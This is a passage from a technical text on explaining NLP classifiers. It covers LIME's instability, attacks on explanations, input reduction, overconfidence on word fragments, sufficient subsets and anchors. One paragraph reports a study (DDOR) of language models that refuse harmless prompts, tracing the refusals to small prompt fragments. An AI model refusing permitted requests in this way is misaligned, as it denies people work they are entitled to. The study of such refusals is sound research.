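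In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues tested LIME on data they had generated, so they knew which inputs decided each label. Each example had eight numbers, a few of which divided the data into six regions. Within each region, three numbers decided the label. For several regions, LIME with its usual sampling mostly picked the numbers that separated the regions. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times closer to the point in one of these regions, LIME found the three numbers that mattered there. With a real text model, nobody knows in advance which words decide the label, and a user has to decide whether to ask what matters close to the input or what separates wider regions before choosing a bandwidth.

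### How much the weights vary between runs

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change when the program draws different random copies of the text, or when someone chooses another bandwidth or slightly edits the text. Drawing more copies reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove the differences between bandwidths, because the weights approach different values for each bandwidth. Editing the text changes the black box's input, so the correct explanation may change too.

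Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem on sampling error gives the number of copies that guarantees the weights lie close to their fixed values. This number grows with d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential factor is e^160, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a text with 30 distinct words, d⁹ alone is about 2 × 10¹³. No one could run a model that many times, so the guarantee has no practical use at the default setting.

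The bound is this large because the proof treats every copy as if it had the smallest possible weight, and uses that weight several times. At the default bandwidth, the smallest weight is about 0.0003, the weight of an empty text. Most copies have far larger weights, and LIME was much steadier in practice than the bound suggests. In 100 repeated runs with 5,000 copies each, the word weights stayed close to the predicted values, and results were as good for a review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29. With 50 copies, the word weights varied widely.

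The standard error formula for regression gives a more useful estimate. In a long text at the default settings, a word's weight varies between runs by roughly 0.04 times the surrogate's typical error on a copy. If the surrogate is usually off by 0.2, the weight varies by about 0.008. A word with a weight of 0.3 will stay at the top of the list, but two words with weights of 0.010 and 0.015 will often swap places. The simple models in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments responded strongly to a few words and hardly at all to the rest, whereas a neural network's response to a long review may be spread over many weak words.

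Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and found that the words it selected were consistent for some posts but not for others. One classifier, with 92% accuracy, sorted posts into electronics and cryptography. For one of these posts, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" as the top three words in every run. A second classifier sorted posts into Christianity and atheism. There, LIME selected different words in different runs on the same post, and many of its frequent choices had nothing to do with religion.

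Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation for BERT and two related networks. They varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one made from 5,000. They used rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity between ranked lists that gives more importance to the top. The average similarity was 82% for tweets of about 11 words and 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms of about 29 words, but only 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words. Some of these explanations used far fewer copies than the default, so two default runs should agree more closely. When Burger and colleagues repeated LIME on the film reviews with 4,500 copies and the same model, text and settings, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, so on average a little less than one of the five changed.

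Longer documents need more copies. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, studied a network that labels cancer pathology reports, which are comparatively long. They had used LIME on such reports in earlier work and noted that getting stable results took a lot of computing. Even with the default 5,000 copies, explaining the roughly 13,000 reports they examined for each type of cancer would have taken 65 million runs of the model. They used a gradient method instead, which they could do because they had access to the network's internals.

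*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports a similar trend for sequences of logged events, which vary in length, as texts do. LIME's stability across runs fell as the average sequence became longer. The correlation was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, so length is not the only factor.

### Small edits to the text

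Burger, Chen and Le also searched for edits that would change LIME's explanation as much as possible while keeping the prediction and the text's meaning. Their program replaced up to about a tenth of the words with similar ones but did not change LIME's top words. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

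Across the film reviews, 72% to 75% of the top five words stayed in the top five after such edits. Only 82% to 83% stayed when LIME was run again on the unedited text, so the deliberate search displaced about half a word more than chance did. An attack study that ignores this baseline will attribute changes to the edits that would have happened anyway. Burger and colleagues criticize earlier work that gave LIME only 500 copies for this mistake.

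How unstable LIME looks also depends on how researchers compare two explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's message in which "vomit" was changed to "puked" and "a lot" to "a lots". In LIME's explanation, "heartburn" stayed first and "puked" replaced "vomit" in third place. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.75 by one measure and 0.10 by another. The first measure gives most importance to the top of the list, where "heartburn" had not moved, while the second counts every position where the lists differ.

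They then ran attacks on explanations of a small BERT-type network and counted an attack as successful if it lowered the similarity to 50%. They rescored the successful attacks with versions of the measures that give credit for synonyms. The table shows the results for descriptions of symptoms.

| Measure of similarity | Successful attacks | Successful after credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index (share of words in common) | 98% | 8% |
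| Spearman's footrule (how far words move in the ranking) | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall's tau, as they define it (positions where the lists differ) | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, most importance on the top words | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, importance spread more evenly | 8% | 0% |

LIME looks almost completely unreliable when measured by Kendall's tau, but fairly robust when measured by rank-biased overlap. Burger and colleagues regard Kendall's tau as useless here because it reacts so strongly to LIME's ordinary sampling noise. The more believable rank-biased overlap results suggest that careful edits can substantially change some explanations but not most. The tests covered only short texts, since testing the film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computing. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, a 2025 follow-up,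 adds that any threshold for "enough" change is subjective.

A changed explanation does not prove that LIME made a mistake. These attacks keep the predicted label the same, but the network may reach that label in a different way after the edit, and a faithful explanation should then change. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out that a user who sees an unstable explanation cannot tell whether the instability comes from LIME or from the model. Repeating LIME on the unedited text at least shows how much of the instability is sampling noise.

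### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to get the same explanation twice is to fix the seed of the random number generator. This makes the result repeatable without making it more accurate, because the program just repeats the same sampling error. Researchers have proposed better remedies, several of which Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, describe:

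- S-LIME uses statistical tests to decide whether the explanation is stable and adds copies until it is. This deals directly with sampling error, but it costs more queries, which are already the main expense for long texts.
- DLIME replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure that takes examples from the nearest cluster of training data. Its explanations agree much better across runs, but the surrogate can fit less well, and someone who can only query a model may not have its training data.
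- BayLIME adds prior knowledge about the weights, which steadies them and makes them less sensitive to the bandwidth. The explanation then depends partly on that prior knowledge.
- OptiLIME searches for a bandwidth that balances stability against fit. This gives a reason for choosing one setting, but a stable, well-fitting surrogate may still answer a different question from the user's.
- GLIME draws more copies from close to the original, where LIME would draw them from everywhere and then discount the distant ones. That wastes fewer queries when the bandwidth is narrow, and it improves both stability and fit.

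Knab and colleagues warn that such goals compete. A more local explanation can take longer to compute, for instance, and a more stable one may need the extra time as well. None of these five repairs changes the fact that the surrogate gives each word a single weight. A perfectly stable version of LIME could still return 0.5 and 0.5 for both EITHER and BOTH. (Repairs that rewrite words instead of deleting them address a separate problem, the strangeness of the copies.)

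Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced the linear surrogate with decision trees, which can represent combinations. A tree that checks for "funny" and then for "moving" reproduces either model exactly. On records of network traffic, their tree surrogates reached an R² close to 1, far higher than the linear surrogate's. But a deep tree can also score well by memorising the copies it was fitted to. The records also had only 32 features, while a review with 200 distinct words has far more possible combinations. A tree large enough to capture them may be no easier to read than the model it explains.

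## Input reduction: deleting the least important words

Input reduction deletes the least important word of a text, scores the remaining words again, and repeats this as long as the model keeps its original prediction. It returns only the shortened text, not word weights, and fits no surrogate model. Feng and colleagues found that many of the shortened texts were meaningless fragments. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". They had expected the remaining words to be ones that people also find important, as the top words under leave-one-out usually are.

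### The procedure

The investigator runs the model on the full text, records the predicted label y and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the leave-one-out score of each remaining word in the current text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Check the model's prediction for the shortened text. If it is still y, return to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The procedure preserves the model's own prediction y and never uses the correct answer, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced texts as on the originals. For models that answer a question by selecting a passage, Feng and colleagues required exactly the same passage at every step.

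The lowest-scoring word is the one whose deletion leaves the model most confident in y. A word that counts against the prediction has a negative score, so the search deletes it early, which raises the model's confidence. The search therefore favours fragments on which the model is confident.

For the review "funny moving film", input reduction does better than leave-one-out on model EITHER, for which either "funny" or "moving" is enough. All three words start with a score of 0. If the procedure deletes "funny" first, the score of "moving" rises to 1 while "film" stays at 0, so it deletes "film" next and leaves "moving". Breaking the tie differently also leaves either "funny" or "moving" alone. On model BOTH, which requires both words, input reduction keeps "funny moving".

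If there are only two labels and the importance scores are exact, input reduction stops when deleting any one of the remaining words would change the predicted label. The last deletion it tries is the one that lowers the model's confidence in the original label least, so if that deletion changes the label, any other would too. With three or more labels, or with estimated scores, it might still be possible to delete another word without changing the label.

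Exact scores are expensive because every round needs one query per remaining word. A text of n words can take n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 20,100 for a 200-word review, about four times as many as LIME uses by default. The gradient estimate that Feng and colleagues used instead is

score of word i ≈ e_i · ∂f(y | x)/∂e_i

Here e_i is the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The result is how far the confidence would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the output kept changing at its current rate. Since one pass scores all the words, the same review needs at most about 200 passes, but anyone working with a black box still has to run the separate queries.

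Deleting the lowest-scoring word every time may not produce the shortest text. Feng and colleagues said they wanted to find the shortest reduced texts, which might also be the most meaningless, so they added a beam search. It keeps several partly reduced texts and tries deleting any of the k least important words from each. They set k to 5 and narrowed the search as texts got shorter. At a length of L words, the width is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so a ten-word question has five candidate deletions and a four-word question has one.

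### A question about the Broncos

One example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short paragraphs. In the example's paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model has to mark where the answer begins and ends, so it has two confidence values. It selected "Stanford University" at every step of the reduction.

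| Question given to the model | Confidence (start, end) | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
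| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

After the first deletion, the question no longer identifies the team. The model's confidence still stays around 0.9 for five deletions and falls only when "Where" is deleted. The model's reliance on "did practice Super" in the last line is puzzling, but the more serious fault appears in the second line, where the model remains confident without the team's name.

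### The 2018 experiments

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks, each with a neural network of the period. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph, and they shortened only the question. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened only the hypothesis. In VQA, a model answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question.

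Beam search reduced the texts to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When the Tesla question was reduced to "did", confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the model classified the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" as a contradiction. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still classified it as a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71, although the premise mentions dancing.

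Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments contained enough information for a person, using 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the full texts and another with the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions with the same number of words, one made by input reduction and the other by random deletion, and chose the better one.

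| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Preferred the reduced text to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 (F1) | 31.72 (F1) | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

(F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct passage.)

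Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts lack the information to support any label. The SQuAD and entailment results come close to supporting this, but the others do not. Averaged over the three SNLI classes, people still got 47% right on reduced texts, compared with 69% on full ones and 33% for random guessing. On VQA, people preferred the reduced questions to random ones by a clear margin, because the remaining words and the picture can still suggest an answer. For example, "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and someone looking at a picture of a yellow flower could reasonably guess "yellow".

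All three tasks have a second input that the procedure leaves untouched, so one or two remaining words obviously cannot be enough. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the text is the only input. In a film review, a single remaining word is less clearly absurd, because "masterpiece" alone would be a sensible reason to predict "positive".

Feng and colleagues also gave fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each class to a network with a different architecture, which made the same prediction as the original model for 81.3% of them, or about 122 of the 150. Both networks had probably learned the same regularity in the data, since an accident of one network's training would be unlikely to carry over so often. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work in which models learned SNLI from the hypotheses alone, because certain words in the hypotheses tend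 to appear with certain labels.

### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct label of each training text, but does not teach it to be unsure about fragments. They compare the reduced texts to "rubbish examples" from image recognition, such as pure noise that a classifier confidently assigns to a class.

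Stopping training sooner would not have solved this problem. Networks tend to become more extreme in their confidence late in training, so Feng and colleagues tested whether overfitting was the cause by running input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results.

The other diagnosis is that importance scores can change sharply after a trivial deletion. One SQuAD question was originally "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After "contest" was deleted, "advertisement" was the most important word. The procedure then deleted "QuickBooks", the least important word, and "advertisement" became the least important. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. They conclude that a coloured map of word scores can mislead readers, because it suggests that the network computes a weighted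 sum of the words, which it does not.

A shift like this can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model. The score of "moving" in EITHER jumped from 0 to 1 in the same way, although both scores were correct and EITHER is a sensible rule. Scores shift whenever words can stand in for each other, which is common in ordinary text. The QuickBooks example is therefore better evidence against treating one set of scores as a full explanation than against the network.

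### Training the model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to repair the overconfidence by continuing to train each network on its ordinary examples and on reduced texts made from its training set. The training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary texts x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the reduced texts x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. The weight λ controls how much the second sum counts. It was kept small, at 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

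| Task | Average reduced length before the extra training | Average reduced length afterwards | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 words | 4.97 words | +0.62 points |
| SNLI | 1.50 words | 2.20 words | +0.01 points |
| VQA | 2.30 words | 2.87 words | −0.07 points |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52. Human performance on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61 F1. Longer fragments are easier to understand anyway, so comparing them with random fragments of equal length is more informative. The preference for the reduced versions over the random ones rose from 53.70% to 62.75% on SQuAD and from 42.31% to 50.62% on SNLI entailment, but barely changed on VQA.

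Feng and colleagues also trained models on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths as the reduced ones. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced texts longer, so training on short texts alone was not enough. Length somewhat overstates the benefit of their main training method, though, because that method penalised confidence on exactly the kind of text that input reduction later searched for.

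### Does the fault lie in the model?

Feng and colleagues argue that the low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" is a failure of the model rather than of the explanation. They are right about that score, because it measures how much the model's confidence falls when the word is deleted, and the confidence barely changed. An explanation that highlighted "Broncos" would have looked better but been wrong about the effect of deleting it.

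Experiments with complete, readable sentences also suggest that such low scores reveal a real weakness in the model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined attacks on SQuAD models that add a misleading sentence to the paragraph. The attacks succeeded when the added sentence changed a meaningful question word to which the model gave little or no importance, and failed when the added sentence lacked a meaningful word with a high score.

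The same argument exists for images. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found small, meaningless sets of pixels that were enough for image classifiers to label test images correctly. If a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation should show them, and a method that prefers sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. These patterns came from regularities in the benchmark images, which suggests the problem lies partly in the data.

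But an unchanged prediction is by itself weak evidence against a model. A sentiment classifier with two labels has to choose one of them for any fragment, even if it assigns them almost equal probability. Feng and colleagues' SQuAD model also had to select some passage. They mention SQuAD 2.0, a newer version of the dataset that requires models to deal with uncertainty.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant, which can bring its confidence closer to its actual accuracy. For a two-label model, this changes neither the predicted labels nor the order in which the model ranks texts by confidence, so input reduction with exact scores would return the same words before and after the correction. The length of a reduced text therefore cannot show whether a model is overconfident. Evidence of overconfidence has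 to come from the model's confidence in the reduced text.

The search makes it hard to tell whether high confidence in fragments is typical of the model. At each step, input reduction looks for deletions that keep confidence high, and beam search gives it more fragments to choose from. Even a model that was usually unsure about fragments might be confident about a few, and input reduction would tend to find those. Attributing the problem to the model requires testing it on damaged texts that were not selected for high confidence.

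### Repetitions on pretrained transformers

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) provides such texts. It tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on five datasets: two for inference between sentences, two for recognising paraphrases and one for sentiment. The texts were damaged in nine ways, some of which, such as shuffling, sorting or reversing the words, did not involve the model. RoBERTa's average confidence on the damaged texts was between 92% and 99%, depending on the dataset. It was therefore overconfident even without a search for fragments that kept its confidence high.

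One of the nine methods resembles input reduction but does not require the prediction to stay the same. It scores all tokens once with the gradient and deletes the lower-scoring half in one step. RoBERTa still kept its label for 69% to 83% of these shortened texts, depending on the dataset, where chance would give 33% or 50%. Crowd workers judged 86% of a sample of them incomprehensible, compared with 8% of unaltered sentences.

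Some of the reduced sentiment examples still make sense, but others don't. "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" became roughly "a–n won do to franchise". RoBERTa still classified this as negative with a probability of 99.96%, though nothing in the string justifies such certainty.

Gupta and colleagues also tested remedies. Three standard calibration methods, including temperature scaling, brought RoBERTa's confidence closer to its accuracy on ordinary text but hardly changed how often it kept its label on damaged text. Entropy training like that of Feng and colleagues worked better, cutting the average agreement with the original label to 35%. However, it lowered accuracy by more than a point on some datasets, whereas the 2018 models had lost almost none. Adding "invalid" as an extra label let the model identify at least 95% of the damaged texts but lowered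 accuracy by up to 1.9 points.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied input reduction in its original, step-by-step form to BERT in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They measured how much of each reduced text was stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that usually reveal little about the label.

| Task | Stop words in reduced texts, no beam → beam of 3 | Reduced texts with only stop words, no beam → beam of 3 |
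|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21.7% → 16.5% | 4.8% → 12.8% |
| Inference between sentences | 16.0% → 10.0% | 2.7% → 5.2% |
| Question answering | 24.2% → 16.9% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Most of the words left for BERT were content words, so "did" is not typical of these results. With the same model, a wider search left only stop words in 12.8% of reviews, compared with 4.8% for the simple version. How absurd the reduced texts look therefore depends partly on how wide the search is.

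The result also depends on how the words are scored. Wang and colleagues showed that gradient-based input reduction can return quite different words for two models whose predictions are nearly identical. When the gradient misrepresents the effect of deleting a word, the error comes from the explanation method. An investigator who can query the model enough times can avoid this error by using exact leave-one-out scores.

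*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction as an explanation method rather than a stress test. It applied the procedure to BERT models that classify the sentiment towards one particular thing in a sentence, to find the causes of their errors. This use requires the model's confidence to be meaningful on unseen inputs. The study reports that the confidence was good enough for most of the examples it discusses to make sense. This is a judgement of plausibility and does not test whether the remaining words represent how BERT reached its predictions.

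### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can act as a classifier if the prompt asks it for a label. The closest counterparts to the 2018 experiments change the procedure. In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) tried to make prompts cheaper by having a small BERT model score the tokens once and passing only some of them to the large model. One of their tasks was sentiment classification. They compared two scoring methods, GlobEnc and DecompX. For o3-mini, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, they also tested keeping random tokens or the lowest-scoring ones. The accuracy of o3-mini on the full texts was about 96%.

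| Tokens that o3-mini received | 60% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring, GlobEnc | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Highest-scoring, DecompX | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Random | 89–90% | about 89% |
| Lowest-scoring, GlobEnc | 76.0% | 62.6% |
| Lowest-scoring, DecompX | 75.5% | 69.6% |

Sentiment is so redundant that the model still got about 89% right with a random half of the tokens deleted. This does not look like a pathology, since a person could also classify "movie good liked much", Raiyan and colleagues' example of a shortened review. More surprisingly, the half of the tokens that DecompX scored highest was less useful to o3-mini than the half it scored lowest, so scores from one model can be a poor guide to which tokens are useful to another.

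Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the test texts during training, but they concede that ordinary robustness or the remaining clues could explain the results equally well. They also derive a bound on the harm from deleting q tokens at once:

harm ≤ C · (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

C relates a token's score to the harm from deleting it alone, and γ limits the extra harm from deleting any two together. Deleting q tokens involves q(q − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 tokens. The second term covers cases like EITHER, where either of two words can be deleted but not both. Input reduction avoids deleting both because it recalculates the scores after each deletion. Raiyan and colleagues did not measure C or γ for their models, so the bound can be used to explain how deletion can fail, but not to predict when.

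*DDOR* (2026) comes closer to the original procedure. It studies language models that refuse harmless prompts, and it looks for the smallest fragment of a prompt that still triggers the refusal. The model's decision has two outcomes, refusing or answering, like the output of a two-label classifier. The search uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers developed to shrink an input that crashes a program. It splits the input into parts, tests the parts and what remains without them, and continues until removing any single element would undo the result. This needs no confidence values or gradients, only the model's responses. One fragment in the study's running example is "create misleading and convincing hoaxes", which makes it easy to see why a model might refuse. (A 2026 study of the examples in prompts, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, also found that deletion could go far without changing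 the output, but it did not shorten the text that the model was working on.)

A language model may also keep its answer because it can work out what is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests, without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models by strategy, and found that some used shallow tricks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model no longer found the right answer.

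More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. On the science questions, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the questions before, and they treat the written reasoning as tentative evidence because it may not describe what the model did. Still, their results undermine the assumption that a correct answer to an incomplete input must come from a flaw in the model or the data.

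The networks of 2018 produced no written reasoning, so nobody can check whether they did anything similar with "flower?". But even a clever guess should come with less confidence than an answer to a complete question, and those networks failed to lower theirs. Newer models are also overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that language models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, even on complete inputs. It was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities of their output tokens. Anyone who runs input reduction on such a model has to score words by either the stated confidence or the token probabilities, and the choice may change which words survive.

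## When a few words are enough for the prediction

At the end of input reduction, an investigator knows that the model makes the same prediction for the remaining words as for the full text. It is natural to say that these words are enough for the prediction, but this can mean three things:

- The model makes the same prediction when it receives these words and nothing else.
- It makes the same prediction for most texts that keep these words and replace the others.
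- It makes the same prediction for every text that keeps these words and replaces the others within agreed limits.

Input reduction shows only that the model makes the same prediction when it is given the remaining words alone. Feng and colleagues' model gave the same answer when the full question about Tesla and Astor was reduced to "did", but this does not show how it would answer other questions that contain "did". Claims about what the model predicts when the other words are replaced are harder to establish and need other methods.

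### The words alone

Let y be the label a model predicts for a text x. A set S of words from x is a sufficient subset if the model still predicts y when it receives only those words, written x_S. Checking whether a set is sufficient takes one query, but finding such a set takes many more.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a similar method called sufficient input subsets, which they intended as an explanation method from the start. It requires

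f(y | x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a confidence threshold that the investigator chooses (0.85 in one of their experiments on beer reviews). Carter and colleagues do not delete a word but mask it, which means replacing the numbers that represent it with average values from the data. They keep masking the least important word until none are left, even after the confidence has fallen below τ. Then they put words back in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ again, which gives one subset. The method masks that subset, searches the rest of the text for another, and continues until the remaining words no longer reach τ. In one beer review, it found three separate subsets that were each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma.

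The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, and each subset needs a new search. Finding three subsets in a 200-word review takes up to about 60,000 queries. If the average input already reaches τ, the method returns no subsets, because no particular word accounts for a prediction that the model makes by default.

### One prediction, several subsets

A prediction can have more than one sufficient subset of words. For the review "funny moving film", input reduction returns both "funny" and "moving" for model BOTH, which needs both words. It returns only one of them for model EITHER, since either is enough. All three words start with a score of 0 for EITHER, so which word remains depends on how the program breaks the tie.

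| First word deleted from the review | Scores of the remaining words | Final result for EITHER |
|---|---|---|
| funny | moving 1, film 0 | moving |
| moving | funny 1, film 0 | funny |
| film | funny 0, moving 0 | funny or moving, after another tie |

A program that deletes the earliest of the tied words returns "moving", and one that deletes the latest returns "funny". For real networks, too, Feng and colleagues' beam search often found several reduced versions of a text with the same minimum length.

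Carter and colleagues' method can show whether another word would have worked equally well. It returns "funny" and "moving" as separate subsets for EITHER, a single subset containing both words for BOTH, and only "funny" for a model that uses just that word.

However, the subsets of words that the method returns never overlap, so it can miss some that are enough for the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give the example of a model that scores the taste of a beer. For "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" with either adjective is enough. Once the method has returned "Tastes" and "good", it cannot use "Tastes" again, so it never finds "Tastes" and "refreshing".

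A word outside the subset may also have affected the prediction. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer. A review that mentions an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste" gets 1 for appearance, 0.6 for smell and −0.6 for taste. The smell and taste scores cancel out, so "amazing" and "appearance" alone produce the same total of 1. This subset omits "good", "smell", "bad" and "taste", although the model used all four, and deleting only "good" from the full review would lower the total to 0.4.

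Removing words can create a sufficient subset that the model did not use for its original prediction. The taste model links each adjective to the nearest aspect, so in "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" it uses the first "amazing". But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are also sufficient, because once "smell" is removed, the model links that "amazing" to "Tastes".

### When adding a word changes the prediction

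A set of words can be sufficient even though a larger set that contains it is not. Negation makes this easy to see. Suppose a model gives these outputs for the review "not merely good" and its parts, where 1 means positive:

| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| not merely good | 1 |
| merely good | 0 |
| not good | 0 |
| not merely | 0 |
| good | 1 |
| not | 0 |
| merely | 0 |

Most people would agree with these outputs, since "merely good" is faint praise. "Good" is a sufficient subset, but adding "not" makes it insufficient. Input reduction never finds "good" here because deleting any single word changes the output, so it stops immediately and returns all three words.

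To avoid this kind of dead end, Carter and colleagues keep removing words after the prediction changes. In this example the three words are tied, and their method finds "good" if it removes "not" or "merely" first, but if it removes "good" first, it too returns the full review. They prove that no single word can be removed from a subset their method returns without the confidence falling below τ. That is true of the full review here, but it does not rule out that two words could be removed together.

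### Most replacements

Two years after LIME, its creators published a method that tests whether a prediction survives most replacements of the other words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of words S for which

P(the model predicts y for z, given that z contains S) ≥ τ

Here z is a random variation of the text, and the probability on the left is the anchor's precision. They set τ to 0.95. They create the variations by swapping words outside S for random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad".

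The precision is too hard to compute exactly, so Ribeiro and colleagues estimate it from samples and accept an anchor only if they are 95% confident that its precision reaches τ. The search starts with no words and adds one at a time. It keeps the ten best candidates at each length and draws more samples when the estimates are too uncertain to show which candidates are better. If it finds several anchors, it chooses the one with the largest coverage, the share of random variations that contain the anchor's words. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

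An anchor's precision depends on how the variations are made. Suppose the variations of "not merely good" always keep "good", and keep each of the other two words half the time, otherwise replacing it with a word that does not affect the model. "Good" then has a precision of only 0.5, although it is a sufficient subset. If the variations keep each of the other words only 2% of the time, the precision of "good" is 0.96 and it counts as an anchor. Adding "not" to this anchor would reduce the precision to 0.02, because the output would be positive only when "merely" was also present. So an anchor can stop being an anchor when a word is added, just as a sufficient subset can stop being sufficient.

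### Every permitted replacement

The strongest claim requires a proof. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, give every word w a set B(w) of permitted replacements. A set of words S passes their test if

the model predicts y for every x′ that keeps the words in S and takes each other word from its B(w).

Among the sets that pass, the method searches for the one with the lowest total cost. Users can assign a cost to each word. If all words have the same cost, the result is the smallest set that passes.

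They represent words as lists of numbers and usually define B(w) as the smallest box around the words closest to w, often the nearest 15 or 25. A box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so the test is stricter than one using only real words. The replacements have to be limited because otherwise usually only the full text would pass.

Queries alone could not establish such a claim in practice, even for a finite list of words. If ten words are outside S and each has 15 possible replacements, there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, texts to test. La Malfa and colleagues use a verifier, a program that works from the network's weights and either proves that no permitted replacement changes the prediction or finds one that does. Because the verifier needs the weights, the method cannot be used on a black-box model.

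If a set passes, every set that contains it also passes, because keeping more words only removes texts from the test. The table below applies the three meanings of "enough" to the example models. The only change allowed is deleting words outside the set, and every combination of deletions is equally likely.

| Review and model | Words kept | Same prediction from these words alone | Share of variations with the same prediction | Same prediction for every variation |
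|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funny moving film", EITHER | funny | yes | 100% | yes |
| "funny moving film", BOTH | funny | no | 50% | no |
| "funny moving film", BOTH | funny, moving | yes | 100% | yes |
| "not merely good" | good | yes | 50% | no |
| "not merely good" | not, merely, good | yes | 100% | yes |

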